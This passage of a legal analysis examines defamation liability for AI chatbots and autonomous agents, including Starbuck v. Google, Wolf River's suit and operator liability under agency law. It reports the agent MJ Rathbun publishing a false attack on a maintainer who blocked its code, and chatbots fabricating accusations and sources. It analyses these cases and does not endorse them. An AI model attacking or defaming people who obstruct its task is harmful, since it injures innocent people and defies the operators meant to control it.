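People who quote or screenshot a post may also leave out the profile that identifies its author as a bot. Such a label seems more likely to reduce the damages, by showing that fewer people believed the accusation, than to defeat the claim.

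### Proving that someone read it

A statement needs only one reader to count as published, but OpenAI argued in 2023 that its chatbot had published nothing. Cason's final decision rested on other grounds. OpenAI's argument has some basis, because a chatbot's user helps produce the answer. Quinn Emanuel accepts that one user may be enough, but only if a court regards the company, rather than the person who typed the prompts, as the speaker. An agent's blog post avoids part of this problem because its readers did not help write it. Which of the people and companies behind the agent published the post is a separate question.

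It should also be easier to prove that someone received the statement when it is posted publicly. Chatbot conversations are private, so a victim may struggle to discover who received a false answer. *Starbuck* shows that a court may infer recipients at the start of a case, but the plaintiff must still prove later that they exist. With a public post, the victim can point to comments, shares and visitor records. Adams notes, citing a 2024 federal appeal decision, that some courts presume publication for periodicals in general circulation without requiring the plaintiff to identify a reader.

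A court may be less willing to presume that a new blog with no followers has readers. Agents can produce many pages that no person ever opens, and the only visitors may be search engines' indexing programs or other agents. A page that only these programs have read probably does not count as published, because they are not people. That would change once a person read the page or an AI search tool repeated the accusation to someone.

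### One post copied, or a new falsehood for each user

People who republish AI-generated falsehoods can be liable for repeating a libel, Quinn Emanuel warns. Their prompts and the answers they received may show whether they had reason to doubt the claim. If a news site copies an agent's accusation without checking it, the victim gains a second possible defendant, who may be much easier to find than the agent's operator. The original publisher can often be liable as well for harm from reasonably foreseeable repetition. An operator who told an agent to promote its posts on several social networks would struggle to argue that further sharing was unforeseeable.

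Most American states also apply the single publication rule, which treats a post that stays online as one publication however many people read it. The victim gets one claim for all those readers, and the time limit for suing normally runs from the day the post first appeared. If someone else copies the post to a different site, that person has made a new publication. If an agent rewrites its accusation and posts it elsewhere, the victim would probably have a new claim, though courts have yet to apply the rule to agents.

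A chatbot or AI search tool, by contrast, may have no fixed text to copy because the model generates an answer for each user. Tedone points out that these answers can vary considerably even when the prompts are similar. That makes it hard to establish how many people saw a particular falsehood or to predict whether it will recur. Riehl and Walters could not reproduce the error in their case, but Keene alleges that an overview again placed him in the Butner prison in June 2026, about a year after his first complaints.

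Removing an agent's post at least removes the original, even if copies survive. To correct a model, the company has to stop it from repeating the false claim in different words. The two problems can combine if an AI search tool finds an agent's post and summarises it for its users, now with a real source to cite.

Each newly generated answer is arguably a separate publication, and Quinn Emanuel notes that courts typically judge fault at the time of publication. A complaint that arrives after an agent posts an article can't show what anyone knew when the article was posted. But if a company receives a complaint on Monday about a falsehood its model generated, and the model repeats it to a new user on Friday, the complaint is evidence of what the company knew before Friday's publication.

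## Whose knowledge or carelessness counts as fault

A plaintiff has to show that a person or company was at fault, but when an agent posts without review, quite possibly no one has read the words before they are published. Unless someone had already complained, the plaintiff then has to look for fault in what people did or learned earlier, such as ignoring a warning or letting the agent post unsupervised.

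### Why courts look for a person

The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. The newspaper had printed an advertisement with errors about the police in Montgomery, Alabama, without checking it against news stories in its own files that contradicted parts of it. The Court held that the stories did not prove the newspaper knew the advertisement was false, because the people responsible for printing it would have had to know this themselves. It found that the failure to check showed negligence at most.

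*Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) explains that even when the defendant is an institution, courts ultimately require the plaintiff to prove that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Without this rule, a large company would count as knowing everything in its archives, and a court could find that it had lied even though none of its staff had.

A model's training data resembles those files. It may include accurate information about the person an agent accuses, and the agent may have opened a web page that contradicts the accusation, but neither fact shows what any human knew. The law professor Eugene Volokh also says in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) that the knowledge that matters is the company's, not the AI's.

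A plaintiff might try to get around this through agency law, which often treats an employer as knowing what its employees learned at work. But a court would have to extend that rule to software, which is not an agent in the legal sense. It would also have to decide what the software knew, which a model's output does not reliably show. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports that Google's Gemini answered one prompt by writing that it had "a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Robby Starbuck, the man it had accused of serious crimes. A jury could conclude that a person who wrote both the accusations and that sentence had lied, but a language model produces them in response to different prompts, and the later answer is weak evidence of how it produced the earlier ones.

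Monitoring could still alert people at the company to a probable falsehood. If the company's software flagged an accusation as probably false, and staff saw the flag but let the agent publish it anyway, a court could treat them like an editor who prints a story despite a warning.

### The 22 statements in Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. The judge's account of what happened comes from the complaint and is still unproven. In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Bard, Google's first chatbot, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 Google merged Bard into Gemini, and Starbuck complained on X again. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.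 Starbuck wrote to Google again on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters.

He is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly generated between 14 August and 17 October 2025, all after the letters. Nine accused him of sexual misconduct, assault or abuse, in some cases of a minor. Others described a criminal record, a stalking accusation from a fictitious ex-wife, and a guilty plea after shooting a man in the leg. Four accused him of involvement in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

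Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged damages, publication to anyone else or actual malice. On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams rejected all three arguments. Delaware's rules let a case proceed if success is possible, even if it isn't probable. The summary of Volokh and Bambauer's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion of the case, calls these rules "unusually permissive". A federal court would have required a plausible claim, which is a somewhat higher standard.

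To show publication, Starbuck described two people who had approached him about what they had learned from Google's AI. One was a woman whose mothers' group had been reading an AI-generated biography of him. He also relied on a chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to rely on a chatbot that, by his own account, routinely made things up about him. Adams accepted the figure for now because the software might have kept count of its users and reported the number correctly.

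This seems generous, because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of who received which answers, and models tend to invent suspiciously exact numbers. Starbuck will need better evidence at trial, and his lawyer conceded that identifying the two people would probably be a problem.

Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, applied and that it doesn't presume damages. Adams found that emotional distress was enough even under Tennessee law, and that Starbuck had described his distress in sufficient detail, including his fear that someone would attack him or his family. Starbuck had also reported death threats.

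Actual malice was the harder question, because both sides agreed for the purposes of the motion that Starbuck is a public figure. Adams thought it possible that Starbuck's letters had identified the same accusations and reached the people responsible for policing the AI's output, and that those people could have acted but did nothing. But the court had not seen the letters. Google argued that letters to its lawyers proved nothing about its engineers. Adams would not yet rule out counting the legal department among the people responsible, because running such a product is "certainly a team effort" and few courts have considered how the rule about responsible individuals applies to AI.

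Adams also counted the allegation that Google's AI had fabricated its sources. Courts treat fabrication as evidence of actual malice because a person who makes up a story knows it is made up. That inference does not hold for a language model, which can invent a newspaper article without any employee knowing.

The decision doesn't establish that a company is liable for what its chatbot generates. Google assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on the point. Starbuck may now gather evidence, but to win he must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than he has met so far.

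### The chatbot that accused its maker

Starbuck also relied on an apparent confession from Google's AI, which had allegedly written that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people with whom Google's executives disagreed politically. Google asked the court to infer that someone had manipulated the chatbot into this answer. Adams refused, reasoning that the AI might be able to examine its own programming, learn that Google had designed it to defame people like Starbuck, and report this accurately. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not disregard it before the parties had gathered any evidence.

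This is probably the weakest part of the opinion. A chatbot normally has no record of why engineers made a design decision, and a user who keeps asking whether the company built in a bias can easily get it to agree. Volokh calls the supposed admissions "red herrings" and doubts that they are even evidence of the facts. *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert's 2026 commentary for AEI, also singles out this "sensational" theory. Adams did leave room to reconsider the confession later, when Google's design documents and staff testimony should be available. Those are much better evidence of what Google intended.

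Similar evidence will turn up in cases about agents. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, posted an apology and later wrote that it had deployed itself. A court should not treat either statement as an admission by the operator. Logs of the agent's actions are more useful. If they show that the agent forwarded a complaint on Tuesday and the operator answered it that day, they are ordinary evidence of what the operator knew then.

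### Wolf River and the easier standard

Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company, may not have to prove what anyone at Google knew. According to its complaint in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), its employees discovered on about 2 September 2024 that Google was telling people the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. Google's text cited four web pages. One was the attorney general's announcement of a 2022 lawsuit, which listed ten parties connected with solar power but not Wolf River. None of the other three pages said that the attorney general had sued the company.

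Customers apparently believed the claim. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and that former customers said they had backed out after reading on Google that the company had settled such a lawsuit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the allegation that one customer contacted the company on 5 March 2025 and ended a $150,000 contract, even though the chief executive had explained that the claims were false. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google has not yet had to contest those figures at trial.

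So far the parties have argued in court about where to hold that trial. Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025. On 9 January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to state court because Google had missed a thirty-day deadline. A letter that came with the complaint in March had already given the $24.7 million figure, far above the $75,000 threshold for federal court in such a case. The judge did not rule on any question about defamation.

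Volokh considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than some earlier suits over AI output, because the company appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of lost business. If it needs to prove only negligence, it can win even if no Google employee doubted the statement. Wolf River could argue that Google should have checked whether its summaries matched the pages they cited, which here meant looking for one company's name in a list of ten. The burden of proof is also lower, since a plaintiff normally has to show only that negligence is more likely than not.

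Minnesota's highest court held in *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star and Tribune* (1985) that corporate plaintiffs must prove actual malice against media defendants when the statement concerns a matter of legitimate public interest. Google may argue that a solar company's sales practices are such a matter, and Wolf River may answer that a search engine's summary is not journalism.

A plaintiff who relies on negligence also has to prove it. Mark Walters lost on this point against OpenAI because he offered no testimony, documents or expert report showing negligence, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes. The cancelled contracts also help Wolf River because proving negligence alone may not entitle it to presumed damages.

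Judges can assess whether an agent's operator took reasonable care with a well-known test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required when its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose an agent writes 200 posts a year about named people, and one in 500 contains a falsehood that causes $50,000 of damage. The expected harm is 200 × 1/500 × $50,000, or $20,000 a year. If reading each post takes ten minutes at $30 an hour, review costs about $1,000 a year. Even a reviewer who catches only half of the errors prevents $10,000 of expected harm, so skipping the review looks careless.

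These numbers are invented, and no court has applied the formula to an agent. Still, the example suggests that an agent that posts weather data probably needs no human reader, while one that writes about the conduct of private people probably needs one, or some other check that works about as well.

### What a complaint changes

A complaint about an AI's false statement can supply the human knowledge that is otherwise missing, because a person reads it. Starbuck alleges that Google's executives and lawyers knew about the false statements and that Google kept publishing them. Volokh argues that this might be enough for actual malice if Starbuck can prove it.

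How much a company knows depends on the complaint. People often deny true stories about themselves, so courts don't treat a bare denial as proof that a journalist knew the story was false. But a journalist who receives a denial usually has sources to weigh against it. A company whose model made up the accusation has no such sources, and it can often discover this quickly. Anyone at Google who opened the four links about Wolf River would have seen that they didn't support the claim. A complaint about AI-generated text should therefore probably be treated as stronger evidence of knowledge than the usual denial.

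AI companies can reply that they have no reliable way to stop a model from repeating a claim in new words. Google made a related argument in *Starbuck*, that the plaintiff should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding authority that required the plaintiff to do so at this stage.

The allegations in these cases suggest that filtering out a defamatory claim is difficult. Google's AI allegedly produced the Capitol riot claim on 15, 20, 21 and 27 August. In Wolf River's case, slightly different searches allegedly returned statements about a lawsuit from 2022, another from March 2024, and a version in which the state had already obtained judgments and returned over $300,000 to consumers. A filter that blocked one of those statements would have missed the others.

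A company that cannot correct its model can still stop it from answering. Google could turn off AI summaries for searches that include a particular name, though this would also remove some accurate information and inconvenience other people with that name. Once its responsible staff know that the model keeps generating claims that a man committed rape, leaving the feature on for his name is a deliberate choice. Technical difficulty is a poor excuse for not trying to fix the problem, though it might excuse an attempt that failed.

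The reply is stronger when the new falsehood differs from the old one. James Keene told Google in a 2025 complaint that he was not serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny reports that he is now complaining about an overview from 28 September 2026, which said he had been sentenced for "a marijuana and weapons conspiracy". Keene says he was never charged with a weapons crime. Google could argue that a complaint about a life sentence gave it no notice of the weapons claim. Keene could answer that by then Google had every reason to distrust what its software produced about him. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court said a jury may find recklessness where a publisher had obvious reasons to doubt an informant, and a model that has repeatedly been wrong about one man resembles such an informant.

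An agent's operator has less of an excuse than Google, because the operator can delete the post, take away the agent's account or switch the agent off. But if the agent posts only once, before anyone complains, the plaintiff would have to rely on the operator's later refusal to act. Adams notes that courts have treated a refusal to retract as supporting an inference of actual malice. Under an older rule, a property owner who knowingly leaves someone else's libel on display can also be liable for it. A California court applied that rule in *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952) to defamatory writing on the wall of a tavern's men's room. Whether it covers an operator who leaves an agent's post online is unsettled.

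### Eight situations for an agent's operator

The table covers situations where an agent has posted a false and damaging statement of fact about an identifiable person, and the operator did not ask for it. "Complaint" means a specific, credible complaint that reached the operator before the post. No court has decided any of these situations for an agent, so the outcomes are inferences from the chatbot cases and the general rules. They concern only the operator's own fault.

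| Before the post | Private person | Public figure |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint, and nobody read the draft | Unsettled: depends on whether a reasonable operator would have required a check | Unlikely, unless the operator encouraged accusations without evidence |
| No complaint, but a person approved the draft | Likely, if the reviewer passed a serious accusation without checking it | Unlikely, unless the reviewer seriously doubted it |
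| A complaint, and nobody read the new draft | Likely, if the agent repeats the claim | Unsettled: stronger for the same claim than for a new one |
| A complaint, and a person approved the new draft | Likely | Likely, if the reviewer knew about the complaint and the evidence behind it |

MJ Rathbun's operator belongs in the top row if their account is true. Nobody had complained about the article before it appeared, and the operator says they hadn't read it. If Shambaugh is a private person and one of the invented details was damaging, he would have a decent argument for negligence based on the instruction to blog frequently, the line in the agent's personality file against standing down, and the reply "you respond, dont ask me". These would be much weaker evidence of actual malice, because none of them suggests that the operator knew or suspected that a claim about Shambaugh was false.

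Human review affects liability less than one might expect when the plaintiff is a public figure. A reviewer who reads an accusation against a senator, believes it and approves it may have been careless, but carelessness is not actual malice. The plaintiff would need evidence that the reviewer actually doubted the accusation, such as a message asking where the agent had found the story. Someone who never opened the draft could not have doubted its contents, which gives operators a questionable incentive to skip review.

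The hardest case is when an agent repeats a false claim about a public figure after a complaint, and nobody reads the new draft before it is published. The operator knew that the claim was false, but may not have known that the agent would repeat it. If the operator left the same instructions, sources and posting rights in place, a jury could reasonably infer that they didn't care whether the agent repeated the claim. An operator who had told the agent never to mention the person again looks careless at worst.

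The difference between the columns depends on the actual malice rule. Techdirt's *actual malice*, a collection of blog posts on the subject, reports that in mid-2026 the Supreme Court passed up a chance to reconsider the rule when it declined to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's appeal in a case against CNN. Justice Clarence Thomas criticised the rule again when the Court turned down the appeal.

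### Whether deploying a flawed agent is reckless in itself

Everyone who runs an agent knows, or ought to know, that language models sometimes make things up. A Google spokesperson described most of Starbuck's allegations as related to hallucination, according to the ABA Journal. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the operator was reckless in giving the agent a public account, whatever they knew about any particular post.

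Walters made a version of this argument against OpenAI and lost. According to Adams, the Georgia court wanted evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known that this output "would probably be false".

An operator can be almost certain that its agent will publish something false about somebody, yet have good reason to think that each claim is probably true. Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 factual claims about people in a year, that each has a 1% chance of being false, and that the errors are independent. The chance that every claim is true is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, but any one claim is still 99% likely to be true. Actual malice concerns the statement that the plaintiff is suing over, so being almost certain that some claim will be false is not enough.

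One good reason to judge each statement separately is that every newspaper publisher knows the paper will print some errors, and if that general knowledge amounted to recklessness, the protection in *Sullivan* would disappear. The comparison is weaker for an operator who checks nothing, because newspapers employ people to catch errors. In *St. Amant* the Supreme Court indicated that a publisher could hardly claim good faith in printing a story based wholly on an unverified anonymous telephone call. A plaintiff could argue that posting a model's unsupported accusation is much the same, but the newspaper's editor knows what the caller alleged, while the operator may not know that the accusation exists.

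Even so, some deployments could meet the standard. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court held that failing to investigate is not actual malice, but that deliberately avoiding the truth can be. An operator who switched off a fact-checking step because it kept rejecting the agent's most sensational accusations would be at serious risk of being found to have acted with actual malice. The same is true of an operator who told an agent to find a scandal about each of fifty local politicians and post it by morning, knowing that the agent invents one when it finds nothing. Most of those politicians presumably have no scandal to find, so the operator would have good reason to think any particular accusation was probably false.

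## When an operator answers for what its agent does

The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun denied ordering its post attacking Scott Shambaugh or reading it before publication. Whether that denial matters depends on the legal basis for holding the operator liable. A plaintiff could argue that the agent was the operator's instrument, so the operator published the accusation. The plaintiff could also compare the operator to an employer, who is liable for an employee's wrongs even without being at fault. Or the plaintiff could argue that the operator was careless in configuring the agent, supervising it or leaving it running. No court has yet applied any of these arguments to an agent's post, so the conclusions below are inferences from older rules.

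### The agent as an instrument

Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which have rights and duties, from objects, which have neither. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that when an object causes harm, the law normally looks for a responsible subject, such as a dog's owner or a product's manufacturer. They found that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has addressed the question.

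The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) takes the same approach. A comment on section 1.04 describes computer programs as, at present, "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty tool. The words "at present" leave room for a different answer later.

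On this view, an operator who gives an agent a blog resembles someone who sets a machine to print and post letters. The plaintiff must first show that the operator published the text, which under the Institute's older *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts* means communicating it to a third person intentionally or negligently. A writer hasn't published a defamatory letter if a burglar breaks into a desk and reads it, but leaving the letter open on a shared table might be negligent publication.

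An operator who tells an agent to blog wants the public to read the results. A court would probably treat a defamatory post as intentional communication even if the operator never saw it, since newspaper owners also publish pages they haven't read. If the operator told the agent to save drafts and it posted one by mistake, the answer is less obvious, and the plaintiff would need to show that the operator was careless, for instance by giving the agent a password it didn't need.

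An American plaintiff must prove fault as well as publication. The instrument argument prevents the operator from naming the software as the real author, but it doesn't make the operator liable for every malfunction. Live radio raises a similar problem, since stations broadcast callers' words without hearing them first. In a 1976 case against Frontier Broadcasting, a caller had falsely claimed that a former state insurance commissioner lost the job for dishonesty. Wyoming's Supreme Court held that the station's failure to use a delay device was not actual malice. A private plaintiff could have had a stronger case, since they might have needed to prove only negligence.

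### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on a company that denied responsibility for its software. It came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online forum for small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's website chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought the ticket, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

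Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for all the information on it. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

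Riedl and Desai use the episode as an example of what they call the errant tool problem, in which an agent goes beyond what its user wanted. It matters for defamation mainly because a tribunal refused to treat software as a separate speaker. Rivers found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He didn't hold that a company is automatically liable for whatever its software writes.

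Moffatt was dealing with the airline and relied on its answer, whereas a person an agent defames usually has no relationship with the operator and complains about what other people believed. The chatbot also appeared on Air Canada's own website, under its name, so nobody doubted who was behind it. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, even in Canada.

### The analogy with an employee

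Comparing an AI agent to an employee appeals to plaintiffs because they might not have to prove that the operator was careless. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the scope of employment covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control, but not independent conduct by an employee who didn't intend to serve the employer.

An AI agent fits part of this rule well. Someone is an employee if the employer has the right to control their work. An operator has more control over an agent than any employer has over a person, because it can rewrite the agent's instructions, restrict its tools or switch it off at any moment. The work operators assign to agents often includes writing in public.

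Vicarious liability is hard to apply to an AI agent because it makes an employer liable for a wrong committed by an employee, and software doesn't commit wrongs. Software owes nobody a duty of care and has no knowledge or intention that a court could attribute to the operator. The scope-of-employment test also depends on what the employee intended. If a court decides that the agent is an instrument, there is no employee whose fault can be attributed to the operator.

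In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), a reporter for a Cleveland newspaper wrote about a poor family and described the mother's appearance and mood during his visit, although she hadn't been there. The family sued for false light, a claim over misleading publicity that resembles defamation. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the publisher's liability, even though there was no evidence that it had known about the inventions, because the reporter had known and had written the article as part of his job.

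An innocent employer can therefore be liable for a knowing falsehood, but in *Cantrell* a human told the falsehood. If a court applied the same rule to an agent, it might impose liability when no person was at fault. *Gertz* forbids states to do that, at least where the statement concerns a public matter. This limit seems a more serious obstacle than whether software can technically be an employee.

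Section 7.04 of the Restatement partly avoids the problem. Under it, a principal can be liable for authorising conduct that would have been wrongful had the principal done it personally, even if the person who carried it out did nothing wrong. For example, if a man knows a letter is libellous and sends an innocent courier to deliver it, the man is liable. A court could treat an AI agent like the courier, but liability would then depend on the operator's state of mind again, which is what the plaintiff wanted to avoid.

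Vicarious liability is much easier to apply when the operator is a company. Someone on its staff chose the agent's instructions and permissions. If that employee was careless, the company is liable for that negligence in the ordinary way, and the court doesn't have to attribute knowledge to the software. An individual who runs an agent at home has no such employee, so the plaintiff must prove that individual's own fault.

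### Speaking in the operator's name

Apparent authority arises when a principal's words or conduct lead others to reasonably believe that someone speaks for it. Under section 7.08 of the Restatement, the principal can then be liable for a wrong, including defamation, that the agent commits by speaking with that authority, even if the principal had privately forbidden the statement.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied this idea in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). Volunteers on a society committee, one of whom worked for a Hydrolevel competitor, arranged for an official letter suggesting that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe. The competitor's sales staff showed the letter to customers. The society hadn't approved the scheme and gained nothing from it, but the Court held it liable under antitrust law because the letter carried the society's authority.

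An agent that posts from a company's verified account has similar credibility. Readers reasonably assume that the company stands behind the post, even if an internal instruction tells the agent not to discuss individuals. MJ Rathbun's readers, by contrast, had no idea whom it might represent. Riedl and Desai call this the disclosure problem. Agency law encourages a human agent to reveal who the principal is, so that others can decide whether to deal with that principal and know whom to hold responsible.

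Apparent authority doesn't make an operator liable if the agent has committed no wrong, because section 7.08 also requires one. It may still be useful as evidence, since a court has a good reason to treat a company as the speaker if it lets software publish statements under its name.

### What Mobley v. Workday adds

Plaintiffs may also cite *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California about hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleged that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer rejected him. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to continue. She found it plausible that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants. She also declined to distinguish between human and software decision-makers, because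 she thought doing so could gut the discrimination laws.

The 2024 ruling in *Mobley* decided only that Mobley could pursue his claim against Workday. Workday was the alleged agent, not the principal, and the alleged agent was the company itself, a legal person, rather than its program. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) overstates the ruling when it cites *Mobley* as a case in which a company that used AI for hiring "was held liable as a principal".

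The case is also a poor guide to defamation because it was brought under federal discrimination statutes, which define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims were about disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it to, so Mobley could proceed without showing what anyone was thinking. A senator suing over an agent's post would have to show that.

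*Mobley* could still be relevant when a business hires an outside company to run an AI agent. If a restaurant pays a marketing firm whose AI agent falsely accuses a rival of poisoning customers, the firm can be the restaurant's legal agent, because it is a legal person that agreed to act for the restaurant. The firm could be liable for its own carelessness, and the restaurant might be liable too, depending on how much control it had over the firm's work.

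### Carelessness in running the agent

Under section 7.05 of the Restatement, someone who acts through an agent can be liable for negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling that agent. A court could ask much the same questions about an operator's software without deciding what an AI agent is or pretending that it is an employee.

The plaintiff would first identify a particular choice by the operator, such as an instruction that encouraged personal attacks, permission to post without approval, or a failure to read the agent's reports. Hilbert argues that leaving out a safeguard is itself a deliberate choice. The plaintiff would then have to show that this kind of harm was foreseeable and that better care would probably have prevented it. That is fairly easy if the operator skipped a review in which any sensible person would have noticed the false accusation. But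 if the agent backed up its claim with a convincing forged document, the operator could say that a reviewer would have approved the claim anyway.

Foreseeability is difficult because nobody can predict which falsehood a model will produce. Yao discusses one answer, which is to assess foreseeability in general terms. On this approach, an operator can foresee that an agent writing about people will sometimes invent things about them, even if the operator can't foresee a specific invention, such as a bribery allegation. That seems right for deciding whether the operator should have taken precautions. But as Yao points out, this approach doesn't determine how to divide the blame between the operator and the developer, since both could have foreseen the same general danger.

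A plaintiff can't avoid the rules of defamation law by calling the claim negligence. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a public figure suing over a parody for emotional distress still had to prove a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Courts would probably apply similar reasoning to a public figure who sued an operator for careless supervision. For a private plaintiff, the instrument and negligence arguments largely overlap, because a plaintiff who proves that the operator published the post must still prove carelessness.

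The evidence would come mainly from the agent's log, the record of its instructions, actions and approvals. Yao suggests that if the party responsible for the log didn't keep it properly, courts should be able to assume that the missing part would have hurt that party's case. American courts can already do something similar when a party deliberately destroys evidence it had a duty to preserve for a lawsuit. MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the agent's virtual machine, and in a lawsuit would have to explain when and why.

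### "I never told it to do that"

Suppose an agent writes on a public site that a volunteer maintainer took money from a rival company to reject the agent's code. The claim is false, the maintainer is a private person, and the operator didn't read the post. The table compares three instructions that could have led to the post. The outcomes are inferences, and the middle column applies the employee test as if the agent were human.

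| What the operator asked for | Would the operator be the publisher? | Would it be within a human employee's job? | Was the operator careless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Find dirt on this maintainer and post it" | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| "Blog about your work, and hit back at anyone who blocks you" | Probably | Probably | Likely, since attacks on people were foreseeable |
| "Fix bugs in these projects" | Doubtful, unless the operator carelessly left the agent able to post | Arguable | Unsettled: depends on its permissions and past behaviour |

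In the first version, the operator never told the agent to lie, but did ask for a damaging accusation against a named person and did not check whether it was true. The operator chose the target and left the wording to software, which is much like hiring a ghostwriter. If the maintainer were a public figure, the operator's belief would matter more. Someone who honestly expected the agent to find real misconduct might have been careless without being reckless, though an operator who knew that the agent made things up when it found nothing would have a weak defence.

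The second version is closest to MJ Rathbun, whose personality file contained lines about not standing down. Here the operator can truthfully deny ordering an attack on that particular person, but still asked for hostility and gave the agent somewhere to publish it. A manager who told a new employee to hit back at anyone in the way should expect the employee to attack someone. The operator's best argument would be that "hit back" meant criticising decisions, not inventing crimes. A jury might accept that, but an operator who knew that models invent facts should probably have stated that limit in the instructions or checked the posts.

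The denial is strongest in the third version, because the operator gave an ordinary technical instruction and fixing bugs doesn't usually involve writing about anyone's character. A plaintiff could answer that the accusation was connected to the task, because it put pressure on a maintainer who was blocking the code. Much would depend on the agent's permissions, since an agent with an unrestricted account could comment on any project, while one that could only submit code for approval could publish something only through an unusual failure. The reports about MJ Rathbun in early 2026 also make it harder for later operators to say that nobody could have expected a coding agent to attack someone. If the agent had already insulted two other maintainers and the operator had seen it, the third version would be much closer to the second.

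### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars an operator from arguing as a defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The same rule applies to any other defendant who developed, modified or used the AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The law isn't limited to particular kinds of harm, so on its face it includes defamation.

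The law removes a defence without creating a claim, so the plaintiff still has to prove every element of defamation. Defendants keep their other defences, and may offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

The prohibited argument is hard to distinguish from the permitted ones. An operator may not argue that it isn't responsible because the agent acted by itself, but it may apparently argue that it took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the post, even though the agent's independence is part of the reason nobody foresaw it. The ban would matter most if an operator argued that the agent's unexpected act broke the chain of causation, as a stranger's act might. It would matter less in a case about a public figure, who has to prove actual malice. An operator who says it had never seen the accusation is denying that the plaintiff has proved actual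 malice, not raising a defence, and a state law cannot remove that constitutional requirement.

In the second version of the bribery case, AB 316 would therefore prevent the operator from presenting the agent as an independent author, and the parties would argue about the instructions instead. In the third version, a careful operator could still win.

### Proposals to replace the missing state of mind

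The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using software that has none. They conclude that the law should apply objective standards. It could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability. In each case, the people and companies who design, deploy and use the program would bear the cost.

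Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. The actual malice rule exists so that fear doesn't stop people from discussing public affairs, and software doesn't feel fear. They think a false accusation by an AI is more like an injury from a badly designed product than a reporter's mistake, and that the law should give everyone in the chain of production a reason to reduce the risk.

For private plaintiffs, much of this is already the law, since negligence is an objective standard. The proposal would make its biggest difference for public figures, but there it faces the strong objection that liability can still frighten a program's operator, even though it can't frighten the program. A small local newspaper that uses an agent to report on council meetings might stop covering the mayor if every error could lead to damages. Ayres and Balkin could reply that the newspaper can have someone read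 the reports, as it would with a junior reporter. But *Sullivan* protects publishers even when they carelessly fail to check, and only the Supreme Court could decide that this protection doesn't extend to machine-written text.

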